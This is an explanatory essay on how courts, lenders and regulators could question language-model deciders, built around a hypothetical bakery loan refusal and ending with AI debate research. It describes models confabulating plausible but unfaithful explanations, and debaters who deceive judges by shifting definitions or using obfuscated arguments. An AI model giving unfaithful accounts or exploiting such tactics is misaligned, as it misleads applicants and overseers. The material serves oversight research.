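# Questioning AI Decision-Makers with the Methods Institutions Use on Human Ones

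## How institutions question a human decider, and what changes with an AI

Courts, banks, journals, hospitals and public agencies let some people decide on behalf of others, and they have developed ways of questioning those people. Judges write opinions, lenders tell applicants why they were rejected, opposing lawyers cross-examine witnesses, and patients take their scans to a second radiologist. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make or draft some of the same decisions. Nobody designed the institutions' practices for an AI decider ("decider" here means the person or AI system whose decision is in question). A language model can give a plausible explanation of its decision that does not describe what caused it, and its operator can copy the model and rerun it at will. It is an open question which of the practices still work under these conditions.

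In a hypothetical case, a woman who has run a bakery for three years asks her bank for $60,000 to buy a second oven and open a market stall. She sends tax returns, a year of bank statements and a one-page letter explaining that sales fell last winter because roadworks closed her street. A language model processes the file and generates a two-page memo recommending refusal, citing thin cash reserves and unstable revenue. A bank employee skims the memo and clicks to confirm.

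Real lending is already close to this. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the payments and banking trade news site PYMNTS, reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the compliance review of applicants for government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to less than one. This review is separate from the credit decision but closely related to it.

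### What the bank could do with a loan officer

Suppose a loan officer had refused the bakery instead. She would have left a note in the file explaining why, which her manager could read. A judicial opinion is a longer, more formal version of that note. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) calls reason-giving a hallmark of judging, but points out that judges issue many decisions with no detailed reasons or none at all. Having to set out the argument should make a judge think harder and stay closer to the law. Appellate judges say a tentative ruling "won't write" when they find they can't justify it in writing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reasons partly make up for the public's inability to watch its agents at work, which is why the law also requires them from administrative agencies, corporations and trustees.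 Reasons also constrain later decisions. The legal scholar Sherwin writes that judges sometimes state principles from which later outcomes "can and will be deduced". These benefits depend on the decider having access to its own reasons and standing by them. If the officer refused the bakery for holding less than two months' cash, her manager can expect her to refuse a café in the same position next week.

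The bank would also have to send the baker an adverse action notice, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit and which must state the specific reasons. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, calls for the principal reasons and says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against her. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and if a person made the judgement, they must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record. The lender ordinarily has 30 days after receiving a complete application to give notice. The officer may therefore have to reconstruct in week four what she looked at in week one, and the accuracy of the notice then depends on her memory or her notes.

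In editorial and peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who usually report without conferring. The authors answer the criticisms, and the editor decides. A credit committee reviews a large loan in much the same way. Reviewers examine the work and can mostly ignore how the author was thinking, so the method depends little on anyone's self-knowledge. It relies instead on reviewers overlooking different things and on authors caring about their reputations. An author who expects a hostile specialist to read the methods section has a motive to get it right before submitting.

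If the baker sued, the officer could face cross-examination, in which an opponent questions the decider or witness to find contradictions and omissions, often using an earlier statement. The baker's lawyer might point out that the officer approved a florist in March with the same winter dip, and ask what was different. The question is effective because the officer remembers both files, or should, and everyone expects her to give one consistent account of them. She could also lose her job, her standing and, if she lies under oath, her liberty. A witness who agreed with each version the lawyer proposed, and risked nothing by doing so, would be hard to cross-examine usefully.

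A second opinion is a judgement on the same case by another decider, before or after the original decision. It is most useful when the second decider has not seen the first answer. It is valuable because colleagues' errors are at least partly independent. Two officers who trained under the same manager and picked up the same distrust of seasonal businesses will agree about the bakery, and the bank will learn very little from their agreement.

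The losing party can also appeal, asking a higher authority to review the decision and set it aside if it was wrong. The reviewing body usually works from the record, so it needs to know what was decided and on what grounds. Appeal also depends, less obviously, on there being one decision per case. Neither the baker nor the bank can send the same officer the same file forty times and keep the answer they like. The officer would remember the earlier refusals and be somewhat inclined to defend them. With a language model, either of them could easily get forty fresh answers, and it would then be unclear which one is the decision under appeal.

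### How a language model decides, and then explains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the bakery memo has reached its recommendation line, and "decline" has a probability of 0.8 and "approve" 0.2. About one run in five from that point would produce "approve". The same random process also produces every earlier sentence, so two runs can reach the recommendation line with different arguments.

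Many systems have a temperature setting that controls this randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The same input should then always produce the same output, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The bakery's file can therefore yield slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one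 the software picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, but a bank that rents its model over the internet has to rely on the provider to do so.

It may not have the temperature setting either. *Thinking*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that the version of the company's programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that tries to set the temperature. The guide also says that most current models generate working text before answering. In this text the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the ones that fail, and it then draws on the text to produce the answer. The working text, usually called a chain of thought or written reasoning, is sampled token by token like the rest of the model's output.

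Whether a manager can read an AI's chain of thought, as she would read the officer's private notes, depends on which model the bank uses. Anthropic never releases the raw text. At most it returns a summary written by a different model, and on newer models developers see nothing unless they ask for the summary. On several of these models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of hiding the raw reasoning and providing a summary on request for models that support it. A bank that ran an openly downloadable model on its own machines could read the full chain of thought.

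Suppose the baker complains three weeks later, and someone at the bank asks the model why it refused the application. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface as stateless. The bank's software sends the full conversation every time, and the model generates the next turn from that transcript, so no program has been running in the meantime with the decision stored inside it. (A trial feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) Any server with the same model can handle the question, so the explanation may well come from a fresh copy. Developers can also insert text and label it as the model's, so the bank could have a clerk write the refusal and then ask the model to explain "its" decision.

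The fresh copy may also lack the reasoning that preceded the refusal. Anthropic's recent models keep reasoning from earlier turns in context if the bank's software sends it back, but many of its older models drop it. OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 left earlier reasoning out by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it where available. Reasoning is also lost when a conversation moves between OpenAI's model families or from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5.

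Still, the fresh copy is better able to explain the refusal than an official answering for a colleague who has left. When the same model runs on the same complete text, it recomputes almost exactly the internal values that led to the refusal, and its explanation could in principle draw on them. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The older scoring model

Banks were using computers to refuse loans long before AI decision-makers, but traditional credit-scoring models work differently. A traditional model gives points for a fixed set of factors, such as years in business, missed payments and existing debt, and compares the total with a pass mark. The same figures always give the same total. The model produces only a number, with no explanation, so the lender has to derive the reasons with a separate tool.

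The CFPB commentary accepts several methods for doing this. In one, the lender takes the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, computes their average score on each factor, and identifies the factors on which the unsuccessful applicant fell furthest below that average. For the bakery, the largest shortfall might be in "time in business". Statistical models that combine hundreds of factors need more elaborate tools, but the explanation still comes from outside the model, and an auditor can check it against the arithmetic. A language model produces both its decision and its explanation by sampling text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the two match. Some lenders will use both a scoring model and a language model, which will draft the memo from a file that includes the score.

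### Reasons, true and otherwise

*Stated reasons* are those a decider gives for its decision. In the bakery memo, they are thin cash reserves and unstable revenue. *Justifying reasons* are considerations that would support the decision, whether or not they produced it. Thin reserves are a good reason to refuse a loan even if they played no part in refusing this one. *Causal reasons* are the factors that actually influenced the decision, so that changing them could have changed it. If the model would have recommended approval for the same bakery in a richer district, then the address is a causal reason, even though it doesn't appear in the memo and no bank would want to defend it.

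Much of the disagreement about explaining AI decisions comes from confusing the reasons that justify a decision with the reasons that caused it. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as the law expects of human decision-makers, but concede that current technical methods often fail to capture the reasons for a system's output. A memo could meet the requirement for a valid justification without anyone detecting that the address influenced the decision.

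A *faithful explanation* is one whose stated reasons match the causal ones. The bakery memo is faithful if it cites thin reserves and the model would have recommended approval with another $20,000 in the account. *Confabulation*, a term from neuropsychology, is a plausible but false account of one's own decision, given with no intent to deceive. The memo would be a confabulation if it cited the reserves when no balance, however large, would have changed the recommendation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who sincerely give fluent but false explanations of their own behaviour. It suggests that language models may show a structural analogue, a comparison that does not require a model to believe anything. The paper also separates an explanation's coherence, which a manager can judge by reading the memo,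 from its grounding, which the manager can judge only by comparing the memo with the facts.

Three more terms concern copies and repeated runs. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several deciders share, so adding more such deciders does not remove them. For example, ten copies of the model all take the letter about roadworks as a sign of failing trade. *Re-sampling* means running the same model again on the same input, or from the same saved point, to get a fresh answer, as when the bank resubmits the bakery's file unchanged and this time gets "approve". In a *counterfactual re-run*, the bank changes one fact, for example by replacing the winter dip with steady sales, and checks whether the model still refuses. Since the answer can change by chance between runs, the bank would need to run each version several times before concluding that the dip caused the refusal.

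## What the law asks of reasons and of questioning

Legal duties to give reasons serve different purposes, so an explanation that satisfies one duty can fail another. A government agency has to show that the grounds it gave support its decision. A lender refusing credit has to report which factors led to the refusal. A language model can write a good memo, which does much to meet the agency's duty but much less to meet the lender's. Trial courts also expect witnesses to answer an opponent's questions, and US rule-makers have spent three years considering how to handle evidence that comes from an AI.

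### Reasons that justify a decision

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, in an influential 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and in a section of the same name in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). If the bank refuses the bakery because of its thin cash reserves, it is committed to refusing the café too, unless it can find a good ground for an exception. Giving a reason therefore commits an institution in future cases whose facts it doesn't yet know, which helps to explain why legal institutions often give none. Juries return verdicts without reasons, and the US Supreme Court turns away most petitions in a single line.

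Stating a reason creates the commitment, whether or not that reason caused the decision. A judge who reaches a result by hunch and then finds a sound argument for it has still written a proper opinion. Similarly, the model's memo could bind the bank if the bank adopts it as its own. The model can't keep the commitment itself because it retains nothing from one file to the next.

American administrative law makes this idea an enforceable rule. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but made the managers surrender the shares they had bought at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It found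 no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price and disclosed everything. It based the order on principles of fairness that it said courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Court read the cases and found no such principle. The Commission then made a better argument, that managers' great control over a reorganisation and its own long experience justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission could develop stricter standards, but the Commission hadn't done so here. An agency's order has to stand on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

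Courts are more lenient with each other and with Congress than with agencies. An appeals court will affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. Courts also regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, as Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. The Court said it treated agencies differently because Congress had entrusted the policy judgement to the agency. A judge who supplied the missing ground would be making that judgement in the agency's place. Justice Frankfurter (1943) wrote at the end of his opinion that the Court was not demanding a particular form of justification or "artistic refinement".

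The Commission reconsidered and, as Justice Murphy put it when the case returned in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order. So *Chenery* lets an institution keep its decision and find better reasons, as long as it decides again and stands behind the new reasons. The Commission needed a fresh proceeding to do that, and four years passed between the two judgments, but a language model can recast a rationale in under a minute. If an agency can get a competent new justification for any outcome it likes, sending the decision back will correct much less than it used to. An explanation that a fresh copy of the model writes three weeks later, without a new decision, is the after-the-fact defence that *Chenery* rejects, however good it is.

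A related rule limits the questioning of officials about how they reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. Lawyers for the affected businesses questioned him under oath about how much of the record he had read and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned this way, because courts do not probe an administrator's mental processes, just as they do not probe a judge's. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or when the agency made no formal findings, so that questioning the officials may be the only way to learn why they acted.

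The best-known use of the bad-faith exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found the decision reasonable on the evidence but sent the matter back because the only reason given "seems to have been contrived". It also said that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one.

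Together, *Chenery* and the census case require that the stated ground support the decision and have some real connection to it. The census plaintiffs used emails and the order of events to prove that this connection was missing, even though the Supreme Court had blocked the Secretary's deposition. That is encouraging for anyone facing a decision-maker whose own account is unreliable. But courts ordinarily require signs of bad faith before they look beyond the record, and a model that confabulates shows none. If the bakery was refused because of its address but the memo cited cash reserves, the stated reason could be as disconnected from the decision as in the census case, without anyone having intended to deceive. A court might therefore never order the inquiry that would expose an agency's confabulated memo.

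In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) interprets the whole history as a response to this kind of opacity. Courts could not follow the work of expert agencies, so the law required records and reasons that a generalist could inspect, and judges came to ask whether a decision was plausible more often than whether it was correct. US federal agencies now report more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo would extend the record to include a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An agency that significantly changed its model would have to go through a new legal process, as if it had amended the rule that the model applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. A court could then learn how often a system goes wrong on files like the baker's, but the baker still wouldn't learn what went wrong with hers.

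### Reasons that caused it

Credit law is different because the applicant needs the true cause. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, govern the adverse action notice. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the notice must give the factors "actually considered or scored", so the lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car, or replace it with one that sounds more sensible.

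The rule makes sense because the notice should help applicants correct mistakes and improve their chances, and make it harder for lenders to hide discrimination. Suppose the model refused the bakery because it treated an old, repaid debt as current. A notice citing thin reserves would give a respectable reason for refusal and lead the baker to save money unnecessarily.

(A business with revenue of $1 million or less has much the same right as a consumer. The bank may, however, tell the owner about it at the time of application and then wait for her to ask.)

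Regulation B is hard to apply to language models. It recognises statistically validated scoring systems and treats every other method of judging creditworthiness as "judgmental". A memo-writing model would probably count as judgmental unless the lender had validated it as a scoring system. The commentary ties the reasons for a judgmental decision to what the person deciding reviewed, and in the bakery case the only person is the employee who skimmed the memo and clicked. Read literally, the rule would require the bank to report only what the employee looked at, which is almost nothing. On a more sensible reading, the bank has to find out what influenced the model. If the bank also uses a scoring system, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, so a bakery that passed the scoring but was rejected at the memo stage must be given reasons from that stage.

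In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone credit. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau added that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on its sample form, a checklist of common reasons, if that did not reflect the real one. A broad label such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if particular purchases had counted against the customer. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

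The withdrawal removed a clear warning, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons. Neither circular created that duty, so it doesn't depend on the status of the 2023 circular either. The regulation contains no exemption for lenders that don't understand their own software. The requirement doesn't guarantee that actual notices comply.

### Explanation rights in Europe and two US states

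The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides similar protections by different means. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only individuals have these rights, so a bakery company could not use them, though a baker trading under her own name could.

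How much information counts as meaningful was unclear for years, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, resisted explaining it, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

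Like Regulation B, the judgment calls for the causes of a decision, but it also suggests what an adequate explanation might look like. If a language model had refused the woman, its own account of its principles would be weak evidence of the principles it had applied. Running the model again with one fact changed would bear directly on the Court's suggestion, though a single re-run would cover only the fact that someone had thought to change.

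Article 22 can still apply when a clerk clicks to confirm a decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The bakery employee who skims and confirms a memo looks much like that lender.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, even where a human plays a real part. An affected person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems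 of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on the same classification, so the delay would leave few decisions for it to cover in the meantime. Its wording is also looser than the Dun & Bradstreet standard. A bank could describe the model's role accurately ("it drafted a recommendation, which an employee confirmed") without saying much about why the model recommended refusal.

New rules on automated decisions apply in Colorado and California from 1 January 2027. Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces a 2024 act that would have required organisations to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and say how far an AI system had contributed. The new law keeps a duty to explain the system's role after an adverse outcome and a route to human review. California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending, to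 explain on request how the technology processed the person's information to produce its output. They apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, so the employee who skims the bakery memo would not count.

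### Questioning an AI in court

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts changes to the rules of evidence for US federal courts. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, identifies a gap in those rules in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Rule 702 requires an expert witness who relies on AI to show that the method is reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the AI's output through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

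The committee thinks the obvious alternative, the rule against hearsay, probably doesn't apply. That rule generally bars a witness from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it was true. The remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, but in the committee's view "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the draft in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025), a court could admit expert-like machine output without an expert only if the output met the requirements of Rule 702. Simple scientific instruments were exempt. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702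 already covered AI evidence and the proposal addressed speculative needs. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

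The May 2026 redraft is stricter. It ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert who can explain how the AI system reliably produced it. The court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The opponent must get reasonable notice. Under the draft note, courts should ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. The proposed jury instruction is also stricter. The earlier version would have told jurors not to assume that evidence was reliable "or unreliable" because a machine produced it, and the redraft removes "or unreliable".

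If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note advises courts to exclude the output in most cases. But the party offering it can overcome this by calling an expert who describes the system's training and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Evidence of accuracy can therefore substitute for an explanation under the note, but not under credit law, where the lender must give the baker her actual reasons however well its model predicts default. The difference makes sense because a jury wants to know whether the output is right, while the baker wants to know what to fix or contest.

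The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and asked technology experts to examine it in the autumn. In September 2026 the U.S. Courts (2026) still listed Rule 707 as under consideration. Participants in an October symposium were to discuss whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group on civil litigation. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

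The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the committee gave up on hearsay too quickly. His article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. At present no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal that testimony would be hearsay, and courts would use the existing hearsay framework to decide which AI statements to admit. An advantage is that every trial judge already knows this framework. Some of the traditional exceptions would fit AI poorly, though. Courts admit certain statements against the speaker's own interest because people rarely invent things that could ruin them, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which has no money or liberty to lose.

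The claim that an AI can't be cross-examined is also too broad. The committee's examples are facial recognition and a program that compares works of art. Such programs typically return a result and can't answer questions about it. A language model will answer as many questions as a lawyer asks, but it doesn't remember making the decision or face punishment for lying about it, as a human witness would. The redraft's note lets an opponent attack AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies, much as lawyers may attack the credibility of an absent speaker. This could be far more effective against an AI than against a person when the opponent can also question copies of the system.

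Rule 707 would cover only part of the baker's dispute. It would apply if the bank offered the memo at trial to prove that her business was a bad risk, because the memo would then take the place of expert testimony. If the baker offered it only to show what information the bank had when it refused her, nobody would be relying on the model's expertise, so the rule would matter much less.

### Can a model justify what it cannot explain?

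The legal materials suggest a neat division. A duty to justify requires a text that supports the decision and that the institution adopts when it acts. Language models write such texts well. A duty to report causes requires knowledge of what caused the decision, and a model can explain itself fluently without that knowledge. On this argument, AI could draft judicial opinions and agency orders but should not be used for decisions, like refusing credit, where the law requires the actual reasons.

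The division oversimplifies the justifying side. Under *Chenery*, a court reviews the grounds on which the agency acted, and the census case shows that a sound decision can fail because its stated reason was invented. A model's memo can meet these requirements only if someone with authority reads it, agrees with it and decides on that basis, so that its grounds become that person's own. A bank employee who skims the memo and clicks to approve it has adopted it only in name, and a court that accepted the adoption as real would be reviewing a text that perhaps nobody had ever believed.

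It is also too pessimistic about causes. Regulation B makes the lender responsible for giving reasons but doesn't require it to find them by asking the decider. Lenders with traditional scoring models have always worked them out from the arithmetic. A lender using a language model could try counterfactual re-runs instead, though these are harder than reading points off a scorecard because a letter and a year of bank statements contain so many things to change. "Considered" is also ambiguous here, since every word of the file enters the model's computation and most make no practical difference. The lender needs to find the few facts that mattered most, at a cost that makes sense for a $60,000 loan. If it can't, it shouldn't use the model for that decision.

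Defenders of AI deciders can reasonably reply that human officials' reasoning is just as hard to see. A loan officer may sincerely cite thin reserves when the baker's accent put her off. Regulation B concerns what she reviewed in the record, which is much easier to establish than what swayed her, and *Morgan* forbids most attempts to find out what an official was thinking. If the law accepts these limits for people, they can argue, it shouldn't demand perfect self-knowledge from software.

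The law tolerates opacity in human officials, so opacity alone doesn't disqualify a model. But that doesn't show that the same tolerance should extend to models. *Morgan* protects officials from questioning partly out of respect for their office, and courts presume that officials do their duty because they swear oaths and can lose their jobs. Questioning them is also disruptive, and often pointless, since nobody can have the Secretary of Agriculture decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. None of this applies to a program, which can be tested without insulting anyone or interrupting public business. Caputo suggests, more speculatively, that research into the internal workings of models could eventually allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human administrators. Changing a fact in the file and running the model again doesn't depend on that research, so an institution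 that declines to do it can't rely on the law's reasons for not questioning officials.

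## What follows from being able to copy and re-run a decider

A bank that is willing to rerun its model still has to work out what it can learn from the reruns. It can do much of this with logic and arithmetic, without experiments. Copies make some kinds of questioning far more powerful than they are with people, but they also make it easy to collect agreement that means very little, or to keep asking until a convenient answer turns up.

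### Questioning a copy from before the dispute

Researchers have studied how to question copies mainly through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train systems whose answers people can't check directly. They hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

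One of their examples is counting the primes in a huge range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. A range of 1,000 numbers takes about ten rounds, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer could go through, takes 100.

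Debate between perfect players can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer could go through the numbers one by one and store only the running total.

This fails if Alice's claims are vague. Suppose she says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She argues that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges either count, she replies that "between" includes both ends, and lists 2, 3 and 5, or 5 and 7. Both counts are then correct, but she has counted 5 twice. If Bob challenges the addition instead, she replies that the second range starts just after 5. The ranges then don't overlap, but the second contains only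 one prime. No single meaning of "between" makes her whole argument valid, but she can change the meaning depending on which step Bob challenges.

In a case this simple, Bob could ask Alice what she means. With harder concepts, a full definition may be longer than the judge has time to read, and Alice can always choose whichever remaining meaning suits her. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano's 2020 debate rules dealt with this through cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from before he chose which claim to attack, and quote its answer to the judge. The copy can't tell which definition Alice will need. If it says "more than 5 and up to 10", Bob attacks the second claim. If it includes 5, he attacks the addition. Alice could try choosing at random, but then Bob can ask several copies and show the judge that they disagree. Five copies that each tossed a coin between two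 definitions would all agree only one time in 16.

Lawyers do something similar when they confront a witness with an earlier deposition, but a deposition answers only the questions somebody thought to ask at the time. A saved copy of an AI decision-maker can be asked new questions in the state it was in when it was saved. This also takes little effort. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that with a language model it is enough to remove the earlier debate messages from the context and ask again.

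*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with perfect players, cross-examination extends debate to every problem in a class called NEXP, which contains PSPACE and almost certainly much more. In these problems the answer is yes if a valid proof exists, but the proof can be exponentially long. Such a proof is like a ledger with 2¹⁰⁰ entries that must fit together according to certain rules. No transcript could hold it, so Bob and the judge can only ask about a few entries. Without copies, Alice could make up entries as she went along, giving entry 7 one value to satisfy one rule and a different value to satisfy another. Copies of Alice that can't communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms, can't coordinate made-up entries, so they can avoid contradicting each other only by answering from one fixed ledger. Alice is then committed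 to the entire ledger even though nobody has written it down, and if it breaks a rule anywhere, Bob can point the judge to the entries that break it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge may need to read very little. For a computation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more bits to check it.

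These theorems are about ideal players, and a court or bank that borrowed the rules would face practical problems, including baseless challenges. Barnes and Christiano also suggested a version for human debaters, who can't be copied, using teams of two. If Bob suspects that Alice has shifted her definition, her absent partner answers the same question, and Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice. A correct guess wins the debate. But a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation whether or not it's true.

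Another problem is that honest copies sometimes disagree. A model asked whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it might say yes 70% of the time. Two copies would then contradict each other 42% of the time, even though neither is dishonest. Lawyers are good at finding questions like this, so a sensible rule would require the questioner to show that the contradiction matters to the case and exceeds the model's ordinary variation, which experimenters have to measure.

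### Arguments too long for either side to check

The most serious difficulty is that Bob may be unable to find the flaw. The theory above assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that this number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can prove that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. He guesses, she divides that range into ten, and he guesses again. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is one in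 a million.

This is called an obfuscated argument. Human debaters produced such arguments in early trials, so the problem isn't confined to number theory. In the bakery's case, the model might attach a 300-line cash-flow projection to its memo. The baker's accountant is sure the bottom line is wrong because it conflicts with the baker's tax returns, but can't find the faulty line. The bank wins if the rules require the accountant to point to the error.

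Prover-estimator debate shifts this burden. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each of her claims is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't find the false one either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument that neither of them can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit her gains this way, on average, with computing effort comparable to hers.

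The price is that an honest Alice can lose with an argument that is correct but delicate, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many parts at once. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. If the answer to each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the overall answer must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it.)

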